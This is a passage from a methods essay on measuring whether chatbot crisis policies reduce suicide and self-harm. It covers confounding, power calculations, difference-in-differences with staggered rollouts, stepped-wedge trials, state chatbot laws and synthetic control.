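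Visits for suicidal thoughts without an injury are even more ambiguous, because the policy often recommends going to hospital before an attempt. Some policies also cause visits directly. At Spring Health, where Graupensperger and colleagues work, staff may send emergency services if they can reach neither a person at immediate risk nor that person's emergency contact.

Researchers can partly solve this by counting visits for thoughts separately from visits for injuries, and by giving severe injuries their own count. Somebody who arrives unconscious would have come to hospital whatever the chatbot had recommended. Hospital-treated self-harm as a whole is still somewhat ambiguous, so researchers should check severity before treating a small rise after a policy change as proof of harm.

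### Who answers the phone

Graupensperger and colleagues studied what happens when an organisation contacts people at risk rather than only giving them a number to call. The study involved no chatbot and took place at Spring Health, which provides mental-health care through employers and health plans. Its patients fill in regular questionnaires. If a patient's answers show suicidal thoughts, a crisis number appears on screen, and a clinician then tries to reach the patient by phone, voicemail and email.

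The team followed 6,131 people aged 15 and over for six months. Clinicians reached 49% of them within 24 hours. After adjustment for measured differences between the groups, suicidal thoughts recurred in 17.0% of those reached and 22.6% of those not reached. The paper reports this as 30% lower odds of recurrence, which most readers will take to mean 30% lower risk. The risk was about 25% lower.

The two groups differed before the calls. Clinicians reached 71% of people at immediate risk, meaning those with a plan, an intention to act or recent suicidal behaviour, but only 39% of the rest, so about 45% of the reached group were at immediate risk, compared with 17% of the unreached group. In a made-up example where suicidal thoughts recurred in 30% of people at immediate risk and 15% of the others, and the calls had no effect, recurrence would be about 22% among the reached and 18% among the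 unreached, making the calls look harmful. This is confounding by severity, and it can bias any study of crisis services because the people in most danger get the most help.

The team adjusted for the risk category, so that difference can't explain their result, but willingness to get help might. People who were more confident that treatment would help them were slightly more likely to be reached. The team adjusted for this confidence too, but a single question at intake captures only part of what makes a person answer a call from an unknown number on a bad day.

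The groups would not have to differ extremely to produce the whole result. Suppose 80% of those reached and 40% of those not reached were determined to get better, and that thoughts recurred in 14% of determined people and 28% of the others. Recurrence would then be about 17% among the reached and 22% among the unreached, even if the calls had no effect. Nobody knows whether the real groups differed that much.

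Graupensperger and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. They also point out a bias in the other direction. Among people they failed to reach, 32% of those at lower risk and 13% of those at immediate risk booked an appointment within 72 hours, perhaps because of the voicemail. If so, the comparison understates the effect of outreach. But the bookings could also mean that many of these people were about to seek care anyway.

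The team also defined recurrence as another flag on a later questionnaire, so people who stopped filling in questionnaires could not be counted as having a recurrence. The team had no data on suicide attempts or deaths. All six researchers work for the company that sells the service.

More basically, unlike a target trial, the study has no group without the outreach policy, because Spring Health tried to contact everyone. It instead compares people who could be reached with people who could not. This is decent evidence that people who talk to a clinician soon after a flag do better, but weak evidence about how much of that is due to the call. A stronger design would use something that affects who gets a prompt call but is unrelated to the person, such as how busy the team was when the person was flagged.

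### How many deaths a study needs

Suppose researchers split users into two equal groups, give one the new policy and count the deaths. If D people die in total, split roughly evenly, the logarithm of the ratio between the two death rates has a standard error of about 2/√D. For an 80% chance of a result that passes the usual 5% test of significance, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors away from zero. Solving for D gives

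D ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln RR)²

where RR is the death rate under the new policy divided by the rate under the old one. For a 10% fall, RR is 0.9 and D is about 2,800 deaths.

The CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury* reports 48,824 suicides in the United States for 2024, or 14.4 per 100,000 people. *Mortality in the United States*, by Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), gives a nearly identical provisional count of 48,789 for 2025. At a rate of 14.4 per 100,000, a study would need about 20 million person-years to observe 2,800 deaths, such as 10 million people in each of two groups for one year. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives a lower rate of 13.7 because it adjusts for the population's age mix, but a study has to count deaths as they occur.

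The mix of users affects the required study size more than the choice of official rate does. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) reports a 2024 suicide rate of 23.2 per 100,000 for men and 5.7 for women, so the same study would need about 12 million person-years among men and 50 million among women.

Twenty million is within reach for a large company. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that about 243 million Americans a week were using conversational AI in December 2025. A 10% effect is harder to achieve, because many people who die by suicide will never have told a chatbot about it, and a crisis policy can do little for them.

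If the policy reaches 5% of the people who would otherwise die and prevents a tenth of those deaths, total deaths fall by 0.5%. By the formula, detecting this drop requires data on about 1.25 million deaths, which is more than 25 years of all suicides in the United States. The required number of deaths is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect one-twentieth as large requires about 400 times as many deaths.

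Even if researchers could assign all 243 million users to one policy or the other and trace every death for a year, they would have about 35,000 deaths, enough to detect a fall of 3% but nothing much smaller.

### The same sum for self-harm

A study of hospital-treated self-harm needs the same number of events, but they accumulate faster. The US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion estimates that there were 163.5 emergency visits for non-fatal self-harm per 100,000 people aged 10 and over in 2022. *National Self-Harm Registry Ireland Annual Report 2024* (Joyce, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 181 people treated per 100,000. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Intentional self-harm hospitalisations by states and territories* gives a rate of 90 per 100,000 for 2023–24, but it counts hospitalisations.

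| Outcome | Rate per 100,000 a year | Person-years to detect a 10% fall | Person-years to detect a 0.5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, United States | 14.4 | 20 million | 8.7 billion |
| Hospitalisation for self-harm, Australia | 90 | 3.1 million | 1.4 billion |
| Emergency visit for self-harm, United States | 163.5 | 1.7 million | 760 million |
| Person treated in hospital for self-harm, Ireland | 181 | 1.6 million | 690 million |

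These rates vary widely between sources. For 2020, the American office gives 146.6 visits per 100,000, while Medical Xpress (2024) reported an analysis of another national survey that gave 871. With the higher rate, a study would appear to need only a sixth as many people. Researchers should therefore take the rate from the same records they will use to measure outcomes. Tracking the official figure would not be enough, because the margin of error on the 2022 estimate is about 20% either way and a real fall of 10% would be too small to detect.

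The required sample size also depends heavily on age. Among Americans aged 15 to 17, the 2022 self-harm rate was about 700 per 100,000, which lowers the requirement for detecting a 10% fall to about 400,000 person-years. For people over 65, it would be 8 million. So a policy for teenagers, such as ChatGPT for Teens, is much easier to evaluate on self-harm than a policy for older adults.

The choice of estimand matters even more than age. In the invented company with 200 prevented cases, 2% of flagged users needed hospital treatment in a year, so researchers could detect the 10% fall by following about 140,000 flagged users for a year. The same 200 cases would be a 1.25% fall among all users, which would take about 124 million person-years to detect, and a 0.2% fall in the whole country, which would take about 4.5 billion. This is the best argument for studying flagged users, provided that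 a frozen detector defines them. But the study could miss harm to everyone else, which researchers would have to look for with more common outcomes, such as how often users mention suicide.

### Clustering

All these figures assume that events are independent, which is too optimistic. Joyce and colleagues estimate that 9,436 people made 12,621 visits to Irish hospitals for self-harm in 2024. The 2% of patients with five or more visits accounted for 12% of the visits the registry recorded. If a few such patients were in the same group by chance, they could by themselves create a difference between policies. Counting each person once, at their first event, avoids this.

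People in the same place or organisation also resemble each other, which matters when a whole state or employer gets the policy together. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people per cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. Graupensperger and colleagues found values of ρ between 0.02 and 0.12 for employers and health plans, with an average of 18 people in each. Had Spring Health introduced its outreach one employer at a time, a study would have needed between 1.3 and 3 times as many people. For very large clusters a tiny ρ is enough. With a million people per state, a ρ of one in a million doubles the requirement.

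A study planned without these numbers will usually find "no significant difference", and a company or its critics may read that as "no effect". With 100 deaths split evenly between two policies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% fewer deaths under the new policy to about 50% more.

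## Staggered rollouts on a platform and difference-in-differences

In a staggered rollout, a company releases one change to different groups of users on different dates. Companies usually do this to catch faults before they reach every user or to avoid overloading their servers. Until the release is complete, researchers can compare users who have the change with those still waiting for it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a chatbot crisis policy, but researchers have used staggered rollouts to study Facebook's arrival at American colleges, an AI writing tool on a petition website and suicide prevention in primary care.

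### Four ways to release a change

A rollout is most useful to researchers when the company turns the change on for a random share of accounts, perhaps 5%, then 25%, then all of them. Until the last step this is a randomised trial, even if the engineers staged it only to check for crashes. But outsiders can't see which accounts had the change at each step, so only the company, or someone it shares that list with, can analyse the trial.

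Outsiders can more easily study a release staggered by country, because the dates are often public and countries keep their own health statistics. The order of release tends to depend on language, law and market size. The researcher compares a handful of countries, each with its own news, holidays and health service.

Releases by app version give worse comparisons, because users partly decide when to update. People with new phones may update on the first day, while people who are struggling may put it off, so comparing versions can also mean comparing different people. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matches public reviews of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, to the version current when each review appeared, but it doesn't follow individual users. If ratings fell after an update, the update may have upset people, or people who were already upset may have become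 more likely to write reviews.

Account types that differ permanently, such as free and paid or teenage and adult, can still give a usable comparison if their outcomes normally rise and fall together. That is doubtful for ChatGPT for Teens, since self-harm tends to follow the school year among teenagers but not among adults.

### Subtracting one change from another

Difference-in-differences is the change over time in a group that got the policy minus the change in a group that did not. In the invented example below, a company gives a new crisis policy to an early group before the second period and to a late group before the third. The figures are the number of people per 100,000 users treated in hospital for self-harm in each period.

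| | Nobody has the policy | Early group has it | Both groups have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 120 | 114 | 108 |
| Late group | 118 | 116 | 110 |

Between the first and second periods, the early group's rate fell by 6 and the late group's by 2, so the estimated effect is

(114 − 120) − (116 − 118) = −4

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 6 to the policy. Comparing the two groups only in the second period would have shown a difference of just 2, because the early group started out higher.

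The estimate is right only if the groups have parallel trends, meaning that both would have changed equally without the policy. The groups can start at different levels, but the early group's rate would have had to fall to 118 without the policy. If it would have fallen to 114 anyway, the policy did nothing. The method also assumes that people don't react before the policy starts. If a company announces in April that it will alert parents from May, some teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot in April, so the "before" figure would already contain part of the effect.

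*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied a fairly clean two-group case, the release of an AI tool that drafts petitions on Change.org. The site opened the tool fully to users in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before Australia. Relative to Australia, the median petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%, and its vocabulary became more varied. Independent raters also judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. Yet the share that drew a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. A chatbot crisis policy could likewise improve compliance with a rubric without improving outcomes.

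A study of a crisis policy could copy several of their choices. They confirmed the launch dates with the site's staff. They excluded the 26 weeks in which the site had tested the tool on some users, because they couldn't identify those users. They also estimated the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not the writer used it.

However, their main comparison uses only Australia, which held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, during the eleven weeks. If the referendum drew Australians to petitions or away from them, the change would look like an effect of the AI tool in the other three countries. A second analysis that added New Zealand and India to the comparison gave similar results, which makes this less worrying.

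### When the early group becomes the control

Many rollouts have more than two dates. The traditional way to analyse them is a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Y(g,t) = α(g) + δ(t) + β × D(g,t) + error

Y is the outcome of group g in period t, α is a fixed level for each group, and δ is a shift shared by all groups in that period. D is 1 if the group has the policy in that period and 0 otherwise, so β should be the policy's effect.

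In the example, the underlying rate falls by 2 each period in both groups. The early group's effect grows from −4 in the second period to −8 in the third, perhaps because by then more of its users have had a crisis in which the policy acted. The late group's effect is −4 in the third period. So the policy helps both groups once they have it, and the three effects average about −5.3.

The regression gives −2. It averages two comparisons, and one of them is the correct −4 from before. The other treats the late group as the one that changed between the second and third periods, and uses the early group as its control:

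(110 − 116) − (108 − 114) = 0

The early group also improved by 6 in that time, because its own effect was still growing, so subtracting its change wipes out the late group's benefit. In terms of the three true effects, the regression calculates

1 × (−4) − ½ × (−8) + ½ × (−4) = −2

The early group's later benefit has a negative weight, so the more it grows, the worse the policy looks. If that benefit had grown to −14, the regression would give +1, and a policy that prevented self-harm in both groups would appear to cause it. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which concerns laws and overdose deaths, shows that this can happen in general. According to *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), negative weights are most likely for groups that have had the policy for many periods and for periods when most groups have it.

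A fading effect causes the opposite error. Users might learn which words trigger the hotline message and avoid them, shrinking the early group's effect from −4 to 0. The regression would then give −6, a larger effect than the policy ever had in any group.

### The repairs

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that β is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in the data. His decomposition lists each comparison with its weight, so a researcher can see how much of a result comes from comparisons whose control group already had the policy. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) applies the decomposition to minimum-wage increases in American states. There, those comparisons had about 20% of the weight and averaged −0.006, while comparisons with states that had not raised their minimum wage had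 about 57% and averaged +0.006.

The decomposition only diagnoses the problem. To avoid it, Callaway and Sant'Anna, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), estimate a separate group-time effect for each group in each period. For a group that gets the policy at date g, the effect at a later date t is

ATT(g,t) = E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | group g] − E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | C]

The first term is the group's average change since the last period before it got the policy. The second is the average change over the same period in C, a control group containing only people who don't have the policy at date t. The researcher then averages the effects in a way that suits the question, for example by time since the policy began. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies this method to software projects that adopted an AI coding tool at different dates, using projects without the tool at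 that point as controls.

In the example, this method gives −4 for the early group in the second period and no estimate for the third, because everyone has the policy by then. Suppose the company had kept a small third group on the old policy throughout, with rates of 119, 117 and 115. The early group's effect in the third period would then be (108 − 120) − (115 − 119) = −8, and the late group's would be (110 − 116) − (115 − 117) = −4, both correct. A company that wants to know whether an effect lasts therefore has to keep some users on the old policy for longer than its engineers need for the rollout.

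### Testing whether the trends were parallel

Researchers can't observe what the early group's trend would have been without the policy, but they can compare the groups' trends before it took effect. An event-study plot shows the estimated difference between the groups in each period before and after the policy began, relative to the difference in the last period before it. If the points before the policy are near zero, the groups were moving together.

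A flat line before the change is weaker evidence of parallel trends than it looks. In the example, with ten million users in each group, chance alone would typically move each estimate by about 2 per 100,000. A real drift of 1 per period could easily go undetected, and it would account for a quarter of the −4. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, warn that tests of earlier trends may lack the power to find violations, and that relying on them causes statistical problems of its own. A longer period of data before the change helps because it gives a difference in trends more time to emerge, as a post on the World Bank's development blog explains.

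A placebo date is a made-up start date for the policy, set at a time when nothing changed. If researchers move the start back by a year, use only data from before the real start and still find an effect of −4, the groups' trends already differed before the policy. Repeating this for many dates also shows how unusual the real estimate is. If 30 of 100 placebo dates give an estimate at least as large, a real estimate of −4 is not unusual.

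A negative-control outcome is one that the policy can't affect but that a suspected confounder would. Researchers who use hospital records could run the same analysis on appendicitis admissions. If these also fell more in the early group, hospitals there probably changed how they admit or record patients, and the result for self-harm is suspect. Finding no difference in appendicitis admissions rules out only confounders that affect both outcomes. Job losses in one country could raise self-harm there without affecting appendicitis, so researchers need several negative controls, chosen for the confounders that concern them most.

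The groups' trends will rarely be exactly parallel, so it also helps to ask how far from parallel they would have to be to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, limit how much the trends can differ after the change relative to how much they differed before it. Suppose that before the policy the gap between the two groups never moved by more than 1 per 100,000 from one period to the next. If other causes could have moved it by as much again after the policy began, the true effect in the second period is between −5 and −3, ignoring chance. The conclusion that the policy helped would fail only if other causes had moved the gap at least four times as much as it ever moved before.

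Real studies often have a smaller margin than that. *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) examines the expansion of Medicaid, American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The simple estimate is that expansion raised insurance coverage by 6.18 percentage points, but zero can no longer be ruled out once the allowed violations of parallel trends reach somewhere between 1.5 and 2 times the largest one before the expansion. That effect is easy to see on a graph, and a small effect on self-harm would probably fail the same test at much smaller violations.

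### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) is the best-known study of this kind on mental health. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in batches, and only people with an email address from an admitted college could join. The researchers collected the dates Facebook admitted 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, and combined them with 17 waves of a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

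They found that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. They calculate that this is equivalent to the number of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 in every hundred. The estimate includes students who never joined, because the survey did not ask about Facebook, but about 85% of students had an account by September 2005.

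The rollout order was not random, because Facebook went first to more selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. Difference-in-differences can still work if that gap was stable, and none of the five methods that Braghieri and colleagues tried showed a trend in the event-study plots before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey wave who had been exposed for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. This comparison does not depend on parallel trends between colleges, and it also showed harm that increased with exposure.

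In their data, four newer methods, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, found that the harm grew over the semesters after Facebook arrived, whereas the standard regression showed a roughly flat effect. The researchers attributed the difference to the standard regression's use of control colleges that already had Facebook. The newer methods could follow the effect for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived, because after that every college had it.

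The study also posed little risk to privacy. The association that runs the survey added the semester of Facebook's arrival at each college to its own records, then removed everything that could identify a college before giving the records to the researchers, who never needed access to anyone's Facebook account. A health agency could do the same with a chatbot company's list of release dates by country or region.

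I would expect a crisis policy to be much harder to study this way, however.

Most students joined Facebook, whereas a crisis policy affects a small minority of users. If a policy improved the mental health of one student in a hundred by half a standard deviation, the college average would move by 0.005 standard deviations, which this study could not have detected even with 360,000 responses. Facebook also had few close substitutes in 2005, while a chatbot user who dislikes a new policy can quickly switch to another chatbot.

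### Starting to use a chatbot is a different question

The closest study of chatbots measures the effect of taking up a companion app. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the Reddit posts of people who wrote about "my Replika" (Replika is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner). They followed each person from a year before to a year after their first post in a Replika forum. After matching on earlier posts and language, they had 1,984 Replika users and three control groups of about 5,700 to 6,800 people each: users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI assistants.

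A classifier trained on a suicide-support forum marked posts resembling suicidal thoughts. Such posts increased more among Replika users than in any control group. The difference-in-differences estimates were 1.39% against users of general chatbots, 0.95% against users of voice assistants and 0.61% against people without AI. Language suggesting loneliness or depression also increased more among Replika users.

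The matching makes the groups similar in what they had written before, and subtracting earlier levels removes lasting differences between people. Neither accounts for events just before a person starts using Replika. Someone whose partner has died may download a companion and start writing about despair in the same month, but would have written this way without it. The study also treats a person's first forum post as the start of use, though it may come long after their first conversation with the chatbot.

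Even if the estimate is right, a company can't use it to decide whether to change its crisis policy. Yuan and colleagues compare using Replika with not using it, but a crisis policy changes what happens to people who already use a chatbot. A companion chatbot could make its users lonelier and still have a hotline message that saves some of them. To study crisis policy with the same Reddit data, researchers would need a policy change that reached some Replika users before others.

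### What goes wrong on a chatbot platform

Bundled changes are probably the most common problem. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of everything that reached the early group first, so if a new model and a new hotline message arrive together, it gives their joint effect. The best solution is to release them at different times. A company could give every account the new model in March and half of them the new message in May, then compare the two halves from May onwards to estimate the effect of the message alone. If it can't wait, it could randomly assign accounts to get only the model, only the message, both or neither. Outside researchers don't control the rollout, so they should describe their result as the effect of the whole release, which can still help a company decide whether to withdraw it.

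A company may also start where it sees the most risk. The early and late groups then have different trends in the outcome being studied. Such differences can be large, as they were among four American health systems that introduced the Zero Suicide model, in which clinics screen patients for suicide risk and give those at risk a safety plan and treatment. Each system chose its own date to introduce the model in its mental-health clinics, between October 2016 and April 2019. In *Zero Suicide Model Implementation and Suicide Attempt Rates*, Ahmedani, Penfold and colleagues (2025) considered difference-in-differences but rejected it because the trends were not parallel. Before the programme, the suicide attempt rate was rising by 0.44 per 100,000 patients a month in one system and falling by 0.24 in another. If those trends had continued without the programme, the gap between the two systems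 would have changed by about 8 per 100,000 in a year, when typical rates were 30 to 40.

Ahmedani and colleagues instead compared each system with its own past, using an interrupted time series. The monthly trend improved by about 0.7 per 100,000 in two systems and 0.1 in a third. They describe the fourth as having a lower sustained rate afterwards, but its median fell only from 35.0 to 34.3. Of the two systems with the largest improvements, one had only about nine months of data after its launch. The other was the one where attempts had been rising, and if it launched the programme because of that rise, part of the later fall might have happened anyway.

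The best way to keep the timing of a chatbot rollout from biasing the estimate is to find out why each group got the policy when it did, and to use only groups whose dates had nothing to do with risk. A company might have released a feature first in Ireland because lawyers there were worried, and in Portugal before Spain because the Portuguese translation was ready. Portugal and Spain give the better comparison, since the translation date probably had nothing to do with risk. Where a new law sets the date, the state may have funded helplines or school programmes at the same time, a problem that affects all comparisons between states.

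A company can change a model's replies on its own servers, but a new button may require users to install an update, and delays in installing it dilute the estimated effect. Researchers should count people from the date the update became available to their group, whether or not they installed it, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing this by the share who installed the update gives the effect on those users, provided that the release had no effect on the others. If the effect on the whole group is −2.4 per 100,000 and 60% have installed the update, the effect on those who installed it is −2.4 / 0.6 = −4 per 100,000.

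Users can also leave. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 flagged users would need hospital treatment for self-harm, and that a new policy changes nobody's risk but annoys 100 users into closing their accounts, including 6 of those 20. The rate among those who remain is 14 in 900, or 1.6%, compared with 2% before, so the policy appears to have cut self-harm by more than a fifth. Researchers can prevent this by keeping everyone in their original group and measuring outcomes outside the app. A user who opens a second account may fall under both policies, so the company should assign the policy by person or household if it can recognise them.

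A policy can also spill over into the same people's use of other services. A person whom ChatGPT keeps sending to a helpline might take the conversation to a companion app with no crisis policy. If that person got worse, hospital records would still capture the harm, but the company's own data would include only a conversation that ended. The best way to address this is to measure outcomes that don't depend on which app a person uses, and to ask a sample of users in both groups which other chatbots they have used. The survey would also measure the migration that Miers and Yeh predict.

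Spillover can also reach people in the comparison group. A teenager who hears from a friend that the chatbot alerted her parents may stop confiding in it before his own account has the alerts. Both groups then change, and the difference between them understates the effect. Researchers can introduce the policy to a whole region at once, as Facebook did with colleges, so that most friends are in the same group. They can also vary the share of users who get the policy, for example none in some regions, half in others and all in the rest. Any difference between users without the policy in the half-covered regions and users in the regions with no coverage would then come from spillover.

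### Drawing lots for the order

In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts under the old policy. At regular intervals one or more groups switch to the new one, in an order set by lottery, until all have switched. Because the order is random, groups that switch early are no more likely than later ones to have rising suicide rates, stricter laws or more attentive users.

*Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* (2024) reports on a staggered rollout at 19 practices in Washington State, with randomly assigned launch dates. Staff learned to screen for depression, assess suicide risk and write safety plans with patients, with help from prompts in the electronic records. About 256,000 patients visited during usual care and 228,000 after the launches. The rate of suicide attempts or deaths within 90 days of a visit was 25% lower with suicide care, at 4.5 per 10,000 patients compared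 with 6.0 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2.6 to −0.4 per 10,000.

This is good evidence that the practices' changes prevented suicide attempts, but it is less clear which changes did so. Per 10,000 patients, safety plans rose by 5.5 and attempts fell by 1.5. If the plans alone were responsible, fewer than four extra plans prevented one attempt, which seems implausible. The practices introduced care for depression and for drug and alcohol use at the same time, and these may account for much of the fall in attempts. Randomising the order in which practices started does not separate these effects, because every practice introduced all the changes together.

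A lottery leaves some other problems unsolved. More groups have the policy in later periods than in earlier ones, so researchers must adjust for calendar time, as the Washington team did. If the effect grows over time, a regression that assumes a constant effect can still give a biased estimate because it uses groups that switched early as controls. And with only 19 practices, or a dozen countries, the lottery can by chance put the most troubled ones first.

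The main objection to a staggered rollout is ethical. If a company believes that a new policy prevents suicides, making some users wait for the sake of a study looks indefensible. The Washington practices had a practical reason to stagger theirs, because the training team couldn't train staff at every practice at once. A chatbot company can often change its replies for everyone overnight, so it would be delaying the policy on purpose.

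Delaying the policy for some users is worse the more certain it is that the policy helps. Suppose 50,000 flagged users wait three months, and 2% of such users need hospital treatment for self-harm each year. About 250 would need treatment during the wait. If the policy prevents a tenth of these cases, the delay results in about 25 more people needing treatment. If firm redirection instead drives people away and raises self-harm by a tenth, the delay prevents about 25 cases. The published evidence doesn't show which is more likely, and a company that releases the policy to everyone at once will probably never find out.

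A random rollout order is easiest to defend for the wording and frequency of referrals, because informed people disagree about whether a change would help or harm. It is also defensible when a feature has limited capacity. Human reviewers check every alert in Trusted Contact, and if a company can't hire enough of them to cover everyone at once, a lottery is at least as fair as any other way of deciding who gets the feature first. Nobody should have to wait for a fix that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for self-harm. Any trial would need a rule for stopping early, based on outcomes common enough to show harm within weeks, such as users breaking off a conversation after a referral and not coming back.

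## State laws and time series across a date

When a company changes its chatbot for all users at once, researchers have no unaffected group of users for comparison. They can instead compare states with different laws, or compare the outcome after the change with its earlier trend. State laws look promising because legislators choose the dates, publish them in advance and specify what companies must do.

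### What the laws require, and from when

New York passed the first state rules for AI companions in 2025 as part of its budget, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. California followed later that year with SB 243, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second Californian law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law's text.

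| | In force | Crisis duty | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm | None |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A published protocol, including referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | From July 2027, a yearly count of referral notices and a description of the protocols |
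| California's Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with crisis duties from 1 July 2027 | For under-18s, referral within the app, plus a parental notice or a direct line to a helpline if the threat is credible and imminent | An independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, with a summary to the Attorney General |

Both California laws apply to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

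The reports required by SB 243 won't show whether the law works. The first will cover 2026, when the law was already in force, so there is no earlier year to compare it with. Companies must report how many referral notices they issued, but not how many users they had or whether anybody called, and the act bars them from adding anything else. A rise in notices would therefore be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's count of hotlines shown to teenagers.

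Adam's Law should produce more informative documents, because auditors must document the tests a company ran to check that its safeguards work. The public will see little of this material, since the full reports stay confidential. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The law does not require a company to find out what happened to a child after a referral.

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. JCOTS names Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington among the states that modelled their proposals on SB 243. Researchers need the date each duty takes effect, which can be long after the signing, and one act may contain several such dates. On a plain reading, Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors on 1 January 2027, including a break reminder every three hours, but its own rules for minors begin six months later.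 The duty to refer users to crisis services continues throughout.

### National products under state laws

Comparing California with states that have no such law won't reveal the law's effect if the company makes the same change everywhere. Suppose a new policy cuts teenagers' hospital visits for self-harm from 700 to 665 per 100,000, and the company introduces it nationwide on the day California's law takes effect (these numbers are invented). Visits fall by 35 per 100,000 in both California and Nevada, so the difference-in-differences estimate is zero, even though the law prevented self-harm in all 50 states.

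This is probably the usual case. OpenAI announced its October 2025 changes for ChatGPT as a whole, not for particular states. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) points out that California's laws have an outsized effect on the global industry because so many technology companies are based there.

Companies may also comply early. OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law and launched ChatGPT for Teens about three weeks before Newsom signed it, more than ten months before the law's crisis duties begin. The Los Angeles Times reported that Common Sense Media's testers concluded the product failed three of the law's requirements, on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. OpenAI disputes the testing. Some of the change is still to come in July 2027 if the testers are right, but most of it has already happened if OpenAI is right.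 In that case, a study that uses 1 July 2027 as the starting date would count months of the new policy as part of the period before it.

The law doesn't prescribe a single policy either. When there is a credible and imminent threat, the final text lets a company either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a helpline, although a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *A Victory for Children*, lists notice to a parent among the requirements. Some teenagers may welcome one option and dread the other. A study of the law would average the effects of the two, weighted toward the choices of the companies with the most users.

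Some parts of Adam's Law could still produce real differences between states. By default, the law will limit under-18s to one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications, and only a parent can change these settings. Companies have a commercial reason to apply these limits only in California. But researchers would then be measuring the combined effect of new crisis rules and teenagers spending less time with the chatbot.

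Much else is changing for Californian teenagers at the same time. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) reports that schools began enforcing limits on smartphones in July 2026, and that in August a coalition of states won a $17 billion settlement requiring Meta to restrict children's use of its platforms. One of the other laws Newsom signed that week targets addictive features of social media for under-16s. If self-harm among Californian teenagers falls in 2027, any of these changes could explain the fall. The effect of SB 243 would be easier to isolate in adults, because its referral duty covers all ages and most of the other measures don't. But this would work only if a company had changed its product in California alone.

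A federal law could limit or eliminate comparisons between states. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. According to JCOTS, it would also block states from passing laws on the same matters, so the researchers would have fewer differences between states to study.

### Building a comparison state

Suppose that a company did confine a change to California. No single state is much like California, but a mixture of states might be. The method of synthetic control builds such a mixture in three steps. Researchers collect the outcome for California and for every state without the change, over several years beforehand. They then give each of the other states a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted average follows California as closely as possible over those years. Finally, they continue the same average past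 the date of the change and subtract it from California's actual figure:

effect(t) = Y(California, t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t)

Y is the outcome in period t, and w(j) is the weight on state j. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

In an invented example, two comparison states have self-harm rates of 120 and 170 per 100,000 before the change. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give an average of 150, which matches California's rate, and the match has held for years. After the change, the two states have rates of 118 and 165, so the weighted average is 146.2. California's rate is 143, so the estimated effect is −3.2 per 100,000.

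Unlike ordinary difference-in-differences, synthetic control doesn't require researchers to assume parallel trends between California and the average of all other states. They compare California with a combination of states whose outcomes moved with California's in the past. The estimate can still be wrong if something else that affects the outcome, such as a limit on phones in schools, begins in California at the same time as the policy.

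To judge whether California's gap of −3.2 is unusual, researchers repeat the analysis for each comparison state as if it had made the change. If California's gap is the largest among 31 states, the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 31, or 3%. Each new state law shrinks the pool of comparison states. With only 15 left, even the most extreme result would have a 1 in 16 chance of happening by luck, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff.

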